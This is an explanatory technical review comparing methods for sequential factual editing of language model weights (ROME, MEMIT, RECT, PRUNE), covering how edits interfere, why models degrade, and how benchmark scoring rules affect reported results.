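# Protecting Earlier Edits in Language Models: RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit Compared

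## How a fact is written into a weight matrix, and why later edits disturb earlier ones

Model editing alters a trained language model's weights directly, without retraining, to change what it outputs about a chosen fact. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". An edit replaces the object, for example with "baseball", and should leave everything else unchanged. Editing is attractive because retraining a large model to correct a few outdated or mistaken facts is very expensive.

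Most of the editors discussed below build on ROME and MEMIT, two methods from 2022. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), a paper on merging edits from several users, credits them with establishing the approach and notes a recurring problem with it, which is that sequential edits gradually degrade unrelated knowledge and general language ability. In sequential editing, each edit to a model starts from the weights the previous one left. An edit may contain one fact or a batch of them, so 2,000 facts in batches of 100 make 20 edits.

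Three groups proposed defences in 2024. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues) introduced RECT, which keeps only the largest relative weight changes from each edit. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues) introduced PRUNE, which shrinks the dominant part of the accumulated change. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues) introduced a method that confines each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use. All three methods are based on the same account of how a weight matrix stores a fact.

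### The output matrix as a store of keys and values

A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the output matrix. Editing methods of this family change the output matrix.

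That matrix, W, maps an input vector k, called the key, to an output vector v, called the value, so that Wk = v. For an edit about Michael Jordan, the key is the vector that enters W at the last token of his name, and the value is what the layer contributes about him at that point. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each hidden unit of the layer as a separate memory cell, with a key that responds to some pattern in the text and a value that favours the tokens likely to follow.

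Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole matrix as one memory instead. If the columns of a matrix K are keys and the columns of V are their values, the matrix W that makes WK ≈ V with the least squared error stores all the pairs at once. Every fact uses the same entries of W, so changing them to write a new fact can disturb the facts written earlier.

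"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used an experiment called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. The experiment ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. It then restored one internal state at a time from a clean run and measured how much of that probability returned. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the contribution of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

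### Writing one fact, then many

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues built to test this account. It first finds the key, by running the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and averaging the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. Next it finds the value. Gradient descent adjusts the vector v itself, with every weight frozen, until putting v in place of the layer's output makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. A second term in this optimization holds the model's completions of "Michael Jordan is a" close to what they were. Only then does the matrix change:

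W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C = KKᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually take and how strongly. The vector Λ is the required change in output, rescaled. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one. It makes W′k equal v exactly and, of all the updates that do so, disturbs the other stored pairs least in squared error. The ROME paper presents the method as a tool for understanding where facts are stored and states that it is not a practical method for large-scale editing.

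MEMIT was the attempt at scale. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the exact constraint and looked for the update Δ that best balances new facts against old ones:

minimize ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The symbols, in the notation of the later papers, are these:

- K₁ holds the keys of the new facts as columns, and V₁ the values they should return.
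- K₀ holds the keys of the preserved knowledge, meaning what the model held before any editing, and V₀ = WK₀ the values that W already returns for them.
- λ sets how much the preserved knowledge counts against the new facts.
- The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so each term is a plain sum of squared errors.

Because WK₀ = V₀, the second term is just λ‖ΔK₀‖², the squared change in the preserved outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and so

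Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the residual, the gap between what the new keys should return and what they return now. The factor RK₁ᵀ pushes the outputs the right way along the new keys. The inverse damps that push in directions which the preserved keys use heavily.

The true K₀ is unknown because nobody can list everything a model knows. Meng's group approximated K₀K₀ᵀ with the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Because this is an average, their usual λ of 15,000 gives the old knowledge the weight of 15,000 typical keys. Raising λ preserved more of the model's original behaviour but made the edits less likely to succeed.

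MEMIT spreads each update over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It computes the target hidden state at the last of these layers, then changes the layers in order, starting from the lowest. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap to the target, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. A single MEMIT update therefore changes six matrices in GPT-J, each by the formula above. The later analyses mostly cover one matrix at a time.

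### Some terms from linear algebra

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular input directions, called the principal directions. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For example, a matrix that stretches one principal direction by 10 and the other by 2 has a condition number of 5. A high condition number means small changes to the matrix can have large effects on how it pairs keys with values.

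In this literature, the null space is the set of vectors orthogonal to every preserved key. If every row of an update Δ lies in the null space, then ΔK₀ = 0 and the preserved outputs do not change. Projecting a vector onto the null space means multiplying it by a matrix that removes any component outside that space. For example, if the only preserved key is (1, 0, 0), the null space contains every vector whose first coordinate is zero, and projection sets a vector's first coordinate to zero.

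### Why one edit disturbs another

A toy case with keys of three numbers and a single output shows the mechanism. W is then one row of three numbers. Suppose that

- a preserved fact has the key (1, 0, 0);
- an earlier edit has the key (0, 0.6, 0.8);
- a new edit has the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its output must change by r.

All three keys have length 1. Of the many updates that would change the new output by r, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm is r times the new key, or (0.6r, 0.8r, 0). Multiplying it by the new key gives 0.36r + 0.64r = r. But W multiplies every key, so the update also shifts the preserved output by 0.6r and the earlier edit's output by 0.6 × 0.8r = 0.48r.

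Each shift is r times the dot product of the two keys, which measures their overlap. The preserved key and the earlier edit's key happen to be orthogonal, so writing the earlier edit did not affect the preserved fact. Writing the earlier edit again restores the missing 0.48r but takes about 0.23r off the new edit. Solving for both edits in one batch would avoid this conflict, because a single update can give both keys their intended outputs. This is consistent with what Meng and colleagues found when they edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J. MEMIT, which wrote all the facts together, reached 98.9% on the prompts used for the edits, while ROME, which wrote them one by one, ended at 50.2%. However, the two runs differed in method as well as order, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from writing the edits in sequence.

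Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the general case for a long run of ROME-style edits. The overlap between an edit with key kᵢ and any other key kⱼ is

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ

and replacing C with the identity matrix gives back the 0.6 and 0.48 of the toy case. After n edits, the output for a preserved key has moved by the sum, over all n edits, of this overlap times the change that the edit made to its own output. For an earlier edit the same sum runs only over the edits that came after it. The oldest edits are thus exposed to the most interference and the newest to none. An editor can count on a sum of zero only if the keys are orthogonal, with angles measured after a rescaling by C.

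In real models, the keys are not orthogonal. Hu and colleagues found overlaps between keys in every layer of the models they tested, which came from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most overlaps were close to zero and their average was zero, but a minority of pairs overlapped strongly. Keys were closer to orthogonal in larger models. Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly until the model fails. That rate should be treated with some caution because shifts of opposite sign partly cancel, though an average of zero doesn't imply that they cancel completely.

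*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) also reports behavioural evidence that edits interfere more when their keys overlap. In one test, the keys came from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. The prompt's last token is often a word such as "is", which many prompts share, so the keys overlap far more. After 300 sequential edits with no protection for earlier ones, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) recalled 26.3% of its edits, compared with 79.7% when the keys came from the subject. Several edits about one subject should also interfere badly with each other, because ROME's key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation. *BetaEdit* lists this case among the limitations of its own method.

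### Three kinds of damage

*Damage to earlier edits* is the 0.48r in the example. The standard MEMIT formula does not protect against it, because K₀ comes from the model before editing and contains no edited facts. Later work adds a history term, which penalises changes to the outputs for the keys of earlier edits. Fang and colleagues include this term in MEMIT's sequential formula, but *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) omits it from MEMIT's objective. Two results labelled MEMIT may therefore come from different methods.

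Researchers usually look for this damage by testing all the edits after making the last one. A low score can mean that later edits overwrote earlier ones, or that some edits never worked, which can happen with MEMIT because its objective is soft. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to test each edit immediately after making it and again at the end.

The 0.6r term is *damage to preserved knowledge*. One can measure this damage inside the matrix, as the size of ΔK₀, or by asking the model about facts that no edit mentioned. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's performance on such questions declined continuously over 2,000 MEMIT edits.

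*Damage to general abilities* means worse performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. Gu and colleagues used eight such tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarization, dialogue and named entity recognition. Fang's group and Gupta's group used a different set of six, with more weight on classifying sentences and sentence pairs, plus MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A claim that general abilities were preserved therefore refers to different tasks in different papers. The toy case does not model this damage. Summarizing a dialogue draws on many layers and on keys that no list of facts contains, and only an experiment can establish whether a small ΔK₀ on Wikipedia text protects such a skill.

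The papers often don't separate the effects of editing on earlier edits, other stored facts and general abilities. Ma and colleagues derive a bound on how far stored pairs of keys and values can drift, and use it to explain the loss of general abilities. Fang and colleagues argue that protecting the preserved keys also protects the abilities the model learned from the same text. Gupta and colleagues report "editing performance" and "downstream performance", but the first combines recall of the edits with whether neighbouring facts have changed.

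Damage to a model's generated text and loss of its edits can occur separately. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 facts, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one on 99.4% of the edit prompts, but its free text became repetitive. A score for variety in generated text fell from 622.4 to 293.9. Making 10,000 edits with ROME had roughly the opposite effect. Variety stayed at 589.6, but recall of the edits was no better than chance.

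### CounterFact and ZsRE

Nearly every number in this literature comes from two sets of test questions, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact to which the unedited model assigns a low probability. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It contains the prompt for the edit, paraphrases of that prompt, prompts about other linebackers whose position should not change, and openings for the model to continue in free text. ZsRE is an older question-answering set in which each record contains a question, a rephrased version of it, and a question about an unrelated fact.

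Both datasets use the same three main scores. *Efficacy* is the share of edits the model recalls from the edit prompt, *generalization* is the share it recalls from paraphrases, and *specificity* is the share of unrelated facts that stay unchanged. CounterFact adds *fluency* (the measure of variety mentioned above) and *consistency*, which compares text the model generates about the subject with a Wikipedia article about the new object.

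ZsRE and CounterFact are usually scored differently. On ZsRE, an edit succeeds if the new answer ranks first among all possible next tokens. The usual rule on CounterFact is looser, requiring only that the new answer be likelier than the old one, even if the model would output neither. Specificity is measured by the reverse comparison, which checks that the true answer is still likelier than the false one for neighbouring subjects. *MetaKE* (2026) calls this pairwise rule common practice, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also uses it. Some later papers, including one by Liu and colleagues, apply the first-place rule to CounterFact as well.

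The choice of scoring rule matters most when a model has broken down. If its outputs no longer depend on the question, either of two answers is equally likely to rank higher, so every pairwise score drifts to about 50%, while scores under the first-place rule go to zero. The table gives figures for Llama-3 8B; those from Liu and colleagues are for the instruction-tuned version.

| Test and rule | Efficacy / specificity, unedited | Efficacy / specificity, broken |
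|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, new answer likelier than old | 7.9% / 89.5% (Fang and colleagues) | 49.7% / 51.3% (Gupta and colleagues, 10,000 MEMIT edits) |
| CounterFact, answer ranks first | 0.4% / 22.3% (Liu and colleagues) | 0% / 0% (Liu and colleagues) |
| ZsRE, answer ranks first | 36.5% / 37.5% (Liu and colleagues) | 0% / 0% (Liu and colleagues) |

Under the pairwise rule, therefore, ruining a model raises its efficacy from 8% to 50%. It can also raise the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the three measures. In the GPT-J experiment with 10,000 facts, that score was 22.4 before editing and 50.3 after ROME had ruined the model. An efficacy of 65% under this rule is only 15 points above that of a ruined model. Under the first-place rule, a specificity of 15% may be close to the unedited model's level.

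A steady specificity score on ZsRE is weak evidence that an editor has left preserved knowledge unchanged. The score uses unrelated questions drawn from a large pool, whereas an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. When Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time, all of them scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% with no edit. Yet one of the seven, plain fine-tuning, got most neighbouring subjects wrong on CounterFact. The ZsRE score does drop once a model collapses, as when 10,000 sequential ROME edits took GPT-J from 27.0% to 0.9%.

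## January 2024: RECT keeps only the largest relative changes

RECT came out of a finding that editing facts in a language model can weaken its unrelated skills. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models reasoned, summarized and answered questions before and after editing, and found that scores fell as edits accumulated. They first posted the paper that introduced RECT on 9 January 2024 and last revised it in October. Under an earlier title, *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, its abstract reports the damage and calls for more research but offers no remedy. The final abstract presents RECT, so the method may be some months younger than the finding.

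### General abilities decline within a few dozen edits

The study tested ROME, MEMIT and two editors of other kinds, KN and MEND. KN looks for individual neurons associated with a fact and changes the matching rows of a matrix. MEND trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. The researchers applied the four editors to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, using random facts from ZsRE. They then gave the edited models the eight tasks, with instructions but no worked examples. The four tasks not named earlier were judging whether one sentence entails another, two kinds of question answering, and classifying sentiment.

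Scores fluctuated from edit to edit, but the trend was downward. In the worst case, a single KN edit reduced Llama-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. General abilities declined even in the short ROME runs, which had 20 edits for GPT-2 XL, 10 for Llama-1 and 40 for Llama-2.

Writing many facts in one batch still damaged the model's general abilities, although it removes conflicts between the edits in the batch. Larger batches usually did more damage than smaller ones, even when the batch was the only update the model received.

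### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, published the same month, studied much longer sequences of edits and also checked whether models still recalled earlier edits. Its three Berkeley authors drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and wrote them one at a time with ROME, never editing the same subject twice. Every few edits, they tested the model on four sentence-classification tasks.

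The damage came in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but neighbouring facts began to change, the share of forgotten edits rose slowly, and task scores slipped. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit broke the model. It lost most of its earlier edits and failed the tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

The Berkeley researchers called the edit that triggers the break a disabling edit. Such an edit destroyed even a fresh model, so the sudden phase of ROME's failure did not result from accumulated edits. On average, disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

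When MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into GPT-J, also one at a time, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits, and the model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. The fact that triggered MEMIT's collapse did not cause one when the researchers made it the first edit. GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks for most of the run, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its collapse.

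*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that single ROME edits from CounterFact could collapse each of the three models it covers. In March, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these disabling edits to ROME's published code. The key k occurs several times in ROME's formula. The code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. As a result, the denominator, which should be (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, combined two different vectors.

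Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* and worked out why only certain facts were affected. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that caused a collapse, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. Dividing by such a small number made the update enormous. Nearly all the affected subjects in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were single words at the very start of the prompt, and in these models the first token's key is unlike any other token's.

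Correcting the code removed the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline. After 5,000 sequential edits of GPT-J, the corrected ROME had a combined score of 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original. The corrected version still recalled 97.9% of its edits, but its specificity was only 59.5%, not far above the 50% of a ruined model. Its weights also kept drifting, and *Rebuilding ROME* describes the loss of general abilities at scale as an inherent limitation of the method. Yang and colleagues left the cumulative damage to future work.

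*Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, a broader evaluation of editing methods, found that these methods preserve general abilities for only a few dozen edits. That is a lower limit than the GPT-J run with MEMIT suggests. The limit probably depends on the model and the tasks as well as the editing method.

### The diagnosis behind RECT

Gu's group attributed the decline to excessive change in the weights. For each entry of the matrix, they computed the relative change

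δ = |ΔW / W|

where ΔW is the entry's change and W its value before the edit. An entry that goes from 2 to 2.2 has a δ of 0.1. The table gives their figures for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The first row averages 100 separate edits, each made to the original model.

| Edits | Sum of absolute changes | Entries with δ above 0.077 | Entries with δ above 0.171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
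| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and seem to be the values that the top fifth and the top tenth of entries exceed after one edit. How quickly the other entries reach them matters more. After 15 edits, nearly three quarters of the entries had passed the lower threshold, compared with a fifth after one edit.

The sum of absolute changes was about 7 times as large after 15 edits as after one. If every edit had pushed each entry in the same direction by the same amount, the factor would be 15. If the pushes had been independent and in random directions, it would be about 4. Successive ROME edits therefore seem to partly reinforce each other, though the comparison is rough because edits vary in size. The table shows no sudden jump of the kind a disabling edit causes, so these figures describe the gradual damage.

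Gu and colleagues interpret the drift as overfitting. In their view, an update contains a core that carries the new fact and many small changes that fit noise in the editing example, and these small changes add up over a sequence of edits. The Berkeley researchers, who saw similar drift, argued instead that an edited layer eventually becomes so unlike its original that the unchanged layers around it can no longer work with its output. The table shows that the weights move a long way but not why this is harmful, so it fits both explanations, as well as the simpler one from the previous section, that overlapping keys cause interference.

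### The rule

RECT, short for RElative Change in weighT, takes the finished update from an editor such as ROME or MEMIT and removes part of it before adding it to the model:

1. Compute δ for every entry of the update.
2. Rank the entries by δ and keep those in a chosen top share, such as 40%, at their full value.
3. Set all the other entries to zero, and add the result to W.

RECT ranks changes by their size relative to the original weight, so it can keep a change of 0.1 to a weight of 1 while discarding a change of 0.5 to a weight of 10. Large weights therefore tend to keep their exact original values. RECT requires no training and no sample of preserved knowledge, only one division per entry and a sort.

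Deleting entries makes ROME's update inexact, so the edit succeeds only if the remaining entries shift the output enough to change the model's answer.

### RECT on the three-key example

The earlier toy case shows how the rule affects individual facts. The preserved key is (1, 0, 0), the earlier edit's key is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the new edit's key is (0.6, 0.8, 0). With r = 1, the full update is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose RECT keeps one of the three entries. The choice depends on the current weights, so the table gives two cases.

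| Weights W | Relative changes | Update applied | Change in new edit's output (target 1) | Shift in preserved output | Shift in earlier edit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without RECT | not used | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.3, 0.8, 0 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 1.2, 0.8, 0 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the first weight is 2, RECT leaves the preserved fact intact but does not protect the earlier edit at all. Reducing that weight to 0.5 reverses the outcome, even though the keys and the intended edit are the same. RECT does not use the keys of preserved facts or earlier edits, so any protection it gives a particular fact is incidental.

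RECT can also do worse than shrinking the whole update. In the last row, the new edit gets 0.36 of its intended change. Multiplying the full update by 0.36 would give the new edit the same change and shift the preserved output by only 0.22 instead of 0.6, but it would also shift the earlier edit by 0.17. With W = (2, 1, 1) the comparison is closer. Shrinking the full update to 0.64 of its size would shift the preserved output by 0.38 and the earlier edit by 0.31, whereas RECT shifts them by 0 and 0.48.

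A real matrix has millions of entries, and the rule keeps a large share of them, so the effect on any one fact will rarely be all or nothing. But the toy case shows that a smaller update isn't necessarily safer for a given fact. Only experiments can show whether RECT helps on average.

### The original experiments

The main tests applied RECT to ROME and MEMIT on the same three models. Keeping the top 40% of entries retained over 94% of the full updates' efficacy and generalization, and slightly improved specificity. The paper's explanation is that the deleted entries carried noise from the editing example, though a smaller update should also change neighbouring facts less. Keeping only the top 20% made the edits themselves less reliable.

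The loss at 40% may be small partly because the paper's definition of success is the looser pairwise rule. An update can lose a lot of its strength and still pass that test, much as the toy edit still gets 0.64 of its intended change.

Gu and colleagues also compared RECT with two other ways of reducing an update to 40% of its entries. One kept a random 40%. The other, which takes more computation, used principal component analysis, a standard technique for compressing a matrix into its main patterns. RECT retained the most editing performance of the three, which is good evidence that entries with a large relative change account for much of the edit.

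However, the random baseline is easy to beat, because keeping a random 40% of entries leaves, on average, only 40% of the intended change in output, so many edits should fail. Two more demanding comparisons are missing. One would keep the entries with the largest absolute change, which would show whether dividing by the weight helps. The other would shrink the whole update evenly until it matched RECT's editing performance, which would show whether choosing entries protects the model better than making the whole update smaller.

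To test general abilities, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL up to 20 times with ROME and tracked its performance on the tasks as the edits accumulated. Edited models did better with RECT than without it on most tasks, including summarization and both kinds of question answering. Deleting more entries preserved general abilities better but weakened the edits.

### Limits of the evidence

Sentiment analysis remained a problem even with RECT, and the paper does not explain this exception. It also lists wider limitations: all its edits came from ZsRE, its case for the method is statistical, with no theory of why general abilities fail, and it was not known whether RECT would still work over a larger number of edits.

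The reliance on ZsRE may matter because a high score can mean only that a model has learned to answer one form of question. ZsRE phrases its edits as questions, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that about 70% of successful ZsRE edits disappeared when the researchers tested the same fact with a sentence to complete. After one edit, for example, GPT-2 XL gave Martha Neumark's new birth date when asked a question, but a different date when completing "Martha Neumark was born on".

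The more serious gap is that the test covered only twenty edits, because RECT treats each update separately and keeps no record of what earlier ones changed. If each edit kept a different, randomly placed 40% of the entries, 92% of the matrix would have changed at least once after five edits. The real sets probably overlap more than this, since entries with very small weights will tend to rank high every time. Even so, the rule slows the drift without limiting it, and twenty edits are too few to tell whether that is enough. Later experiments tested RECT on many more edits, with 2,000 in the comparison by Fang and colleagues and 10,000 in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, which reports that RECT degraded rapidly on ZsRE.

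## May 2024: PRUNE limits the condition number

The RECT experiments had measured how editing weakens general abilities but had not explained why. Four of the five people who wrote the PRUNE paper had also worked on RECT. Ma and colleagues now started from a theory that traced the decline to the condition number of the edited matrix, which rises as edits accumulate. PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing) shrinks the part of the accumulated change that raises this number, rather than trimming each update separately as RECT does.

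### How far a key would have to move

Ma and colleagues start with a stored key-value pair that no edit targets, where Wk = v. After an update ΔW, k generally no longer returns v. They hold v fixed and ask which new key, k̃, would return it from the edited matrix. The model does not change k to k̃, so the further apart the two keys are, the worse the mismatch between k and v.

Matrix perturbation theory, which studies how small changes to a matrix affect the solutions of equations, limits the distance. For a square, invertible matrix the limit is

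‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ (κ / γ) · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, with γ = 1 − κ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

- The left side is the distance the key would have to move, as a share of its length.
- ‖W‖ and ‖ΔW‖ are the largest singular values of the matrix and the update. (Earlier formulas used the same bars for the Frobenius norm.)
- κ is the condition number of W, its largest singular value σ_max divided by its smallest, σ_min.
- γ is a correction for the size of the update. The bound holds only if γ is positive.

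The theorem in the paper covers matrices of any shape. It has two further terms, and the condition number appears in those as well.

The matrix in the earlier example stretches one direction by 10 and the other by 2, so κ = 5. If an update adds 0.5 to the smaller factor, the key that returns (0, 2) changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8), a move of 20%. If the update adds 0.5 to the larger factor instead, the key (1, 0) would have to move by only about 5% to return the same output as before. The bound on this move for any update of this size is (5 / 0.75) × (0.5 / 10), or 33%.

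Ma and colleagues conclude that, as the condition number rises, each new edit can disturb the stored pairs more than the one before, and that these disturbances add up over the sequence.

### What grows during editing

The researchers edited Llama-2 with facts from CounterFact, one at a time, to see whether the condition number rises. It rose quickly with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The smallest singular value of the edited matrix barely changed, so nearly all of the rise came from the largest one. The researchers then measured the largest singular value of the summed updates. For MEMIT and MEND, which change several matrices, the figures cover one matrix picked at random.

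| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Ma and colleagues attribute this to updates that share directions and reinforce each other. In the extreme case, N edits all write the same answer to the same question. Their sum is then N times a single update, and its largest singular value is N times as large. Ma and colleagues call this excess overfitting and argue that removing it should do little harm, since a single update already stores the fact.

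MEND's figures fit this account fairly well, because its largest singular value grew about ninefold between 10 and 100 edits. MEMIT's largest singular value grew too fast to fit. It rose 125-fold between 10 and 200 edits, whereas equal-sized, perfectly aligned updates would have raised it 20-fold, so the individual updates must have become much larger. The largest singular value of a sum of updates can't exceed the sum of their individual largest singular values. For MEMIT's second hundred updates, these individual values must therefore have averaged at least 9, which is more than the largest singular value of its first ten updates combined.

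ROME's jump after 100 edits could instead come from the flaw in the original ROME code that produced disabling edits. The experiments used EasyEdit, a toolkit that integrates the released code of earlier methods, and Ma and colleagues do not state whether their version included the correction.

### The rule

Shrinking the singular values of the edited matrix itself would distort what the model knew before editing. PRUNE therefore leaves W alone and compresses only the accumulated change:

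1. Find σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix W. This is the ceiling.
2. Add up all the updates so far, and decompose the sum into its singular values and directions.
3. Keep every singular value at or below the ceiling. Replace each larger one, s, with σ_max + log_α(s / σ_max).
4. Rebuild the sum with the new values and the old directions, and add it to W.

The base α sets the compression strength. Ma and colleagues chose it separately for each editor, model and dataset. On Llama-2 they used 1.2 for ROME and e (about 2.72) for MEMIT. The table applies the rule to three values from the measurements above, with an illustrative ceiling of 10.

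| Singular value of the sum | Base 1.2 | Base 2 | Base e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 57.61 | 19.6 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| 935 | 34.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

With base 2, the largest singular value of the edited matrix is at most 10 + 16.5 = 26.5. Without PRUNE, it would be at least 925. If the smallest singular value does not change, the condition number rises to at most 2.7 times its original value, compared with more than 90 times without PRUNE. Choosing the base takes some care when the ceiling is low, because with base 1.2 and a ceiling below about 5.5, the formula would enlarge singular values just above the ceiling.

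The researchers also tried a linear rule, which moved each singular value above the ceiling halfway back to it. This helped on GPT-2 XL, but clearly less than the logarithm when there were many edits. Halving the excess would only reduce a singular value of 935 to about 470.

### PRUNE on the three-key example

In the toy case, W has only one row, so its only singular value is its length. For W = (2, 1, 1), the ceiling is therefore 2.45. PRUNE would not change an update of length 1, as in the RECT example, because it is below the ceiling. If the new edit must instead change its output by 10, the update is (6, 8, 0), which has length 10. PRUNE with a base-2 logarithm compresses that length to 4.48.

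| | Without PRUNE | With PRUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Change in new edit's output (target 10) | 10 | 4.48 |
| Shift in preserved output | 6 | 2.69 |
| Shift in earlier edit's output | 4.8 | 2.15 |

The preserved output still shifts by 60% of what the new edit achieves, and the earlier edit's output by 48%. Compression weakens an edit and its side effects by the same factor along any one direction.

PRUNE can do better than this in a real matrix, because the accumulated change has thousands of directions and PRUNE compresses only those above the ceiling. If an earlier edit lies mostly in the smaller directions and a huge change along another direction disturbs its output, PRUNE removes most of the disturbance and keeps the edit at full strength. However, it weakens any edit that lies mostly along the huge direction.

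### The original experiments

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE on GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 and Llama-3, editing one fact at a time. They measured general abilities on mathematical word problems, summarization, question answering and entailment. In the main experiments, they applied PRUNE only once, after the last edit.

PRUNE's effect was clearest with MEMIT. After 100 ZsRE edits, Llama-2's scores on the four tasks fell to nearly zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's with it. Recall of the edits was also very low without PRUNE and fairly stable with it. Since PRUNE compressed the update after all 100 edits, the information needed for the tasks and for most of the edits was still in the weights, obscured by a few oversized directions.

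PRUNE helped MEND much less. Without PRUNE, MEND's performance dropped sharply after about 10 edits, and PRUNE extended the usable range only to about 20. Ma and colleagues conclude that the underlying editor limits how much PRUNE can preserve.

The same number of edits damaged larger models more. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL was largely unaffected, while Llama-2 and Llama-3 scored close to zero. Hu's group found that keys are closer to orthogonal in larger models, so if key overlap were the only factor, the larger models should have been damaged less. But the three models differ in design and training as well as size, so size may not be the reason.

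To examine forgetting directly, the researchers made 200 ROME edits to Llama-2. For the first 100 edited facts, they compared the values the matrix returned right after each edit with those it returned after all 200. In a two-dimensional projection, the two sets of values were far apart without PRUNE and close together with it. The projection captures only the two main patterns of variation, but it agrees with the recall scores.

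### Editing concepts

A further test used ConceptEdit, a dataset whose edits change the definition of a concept instead of a fact about a single subject. The table gives Llama-2's scores in per cent, first for ROME alone and then for ROME with PRUNE.

| Edits | Word problems | Question answering | Entailment | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.1 / 89.4 | 6.5 / 23.4 | 24.7 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 71.7 |
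| 50 | 20.7 / 85.2 | 1.5 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 56.5 | 19.9 / 73.2 |
| 100 | 12.3 / 90.8 | 0.8 / 21.5 | 0 / 53.2 | 28.3 / 46.2 | 5.7 / 64.1 |
| 200 | 0 / 72.9 | 0 / 22.2 | 0 / 46.2 | 10.1 / 35.8 | 5.3 / 46.7 |

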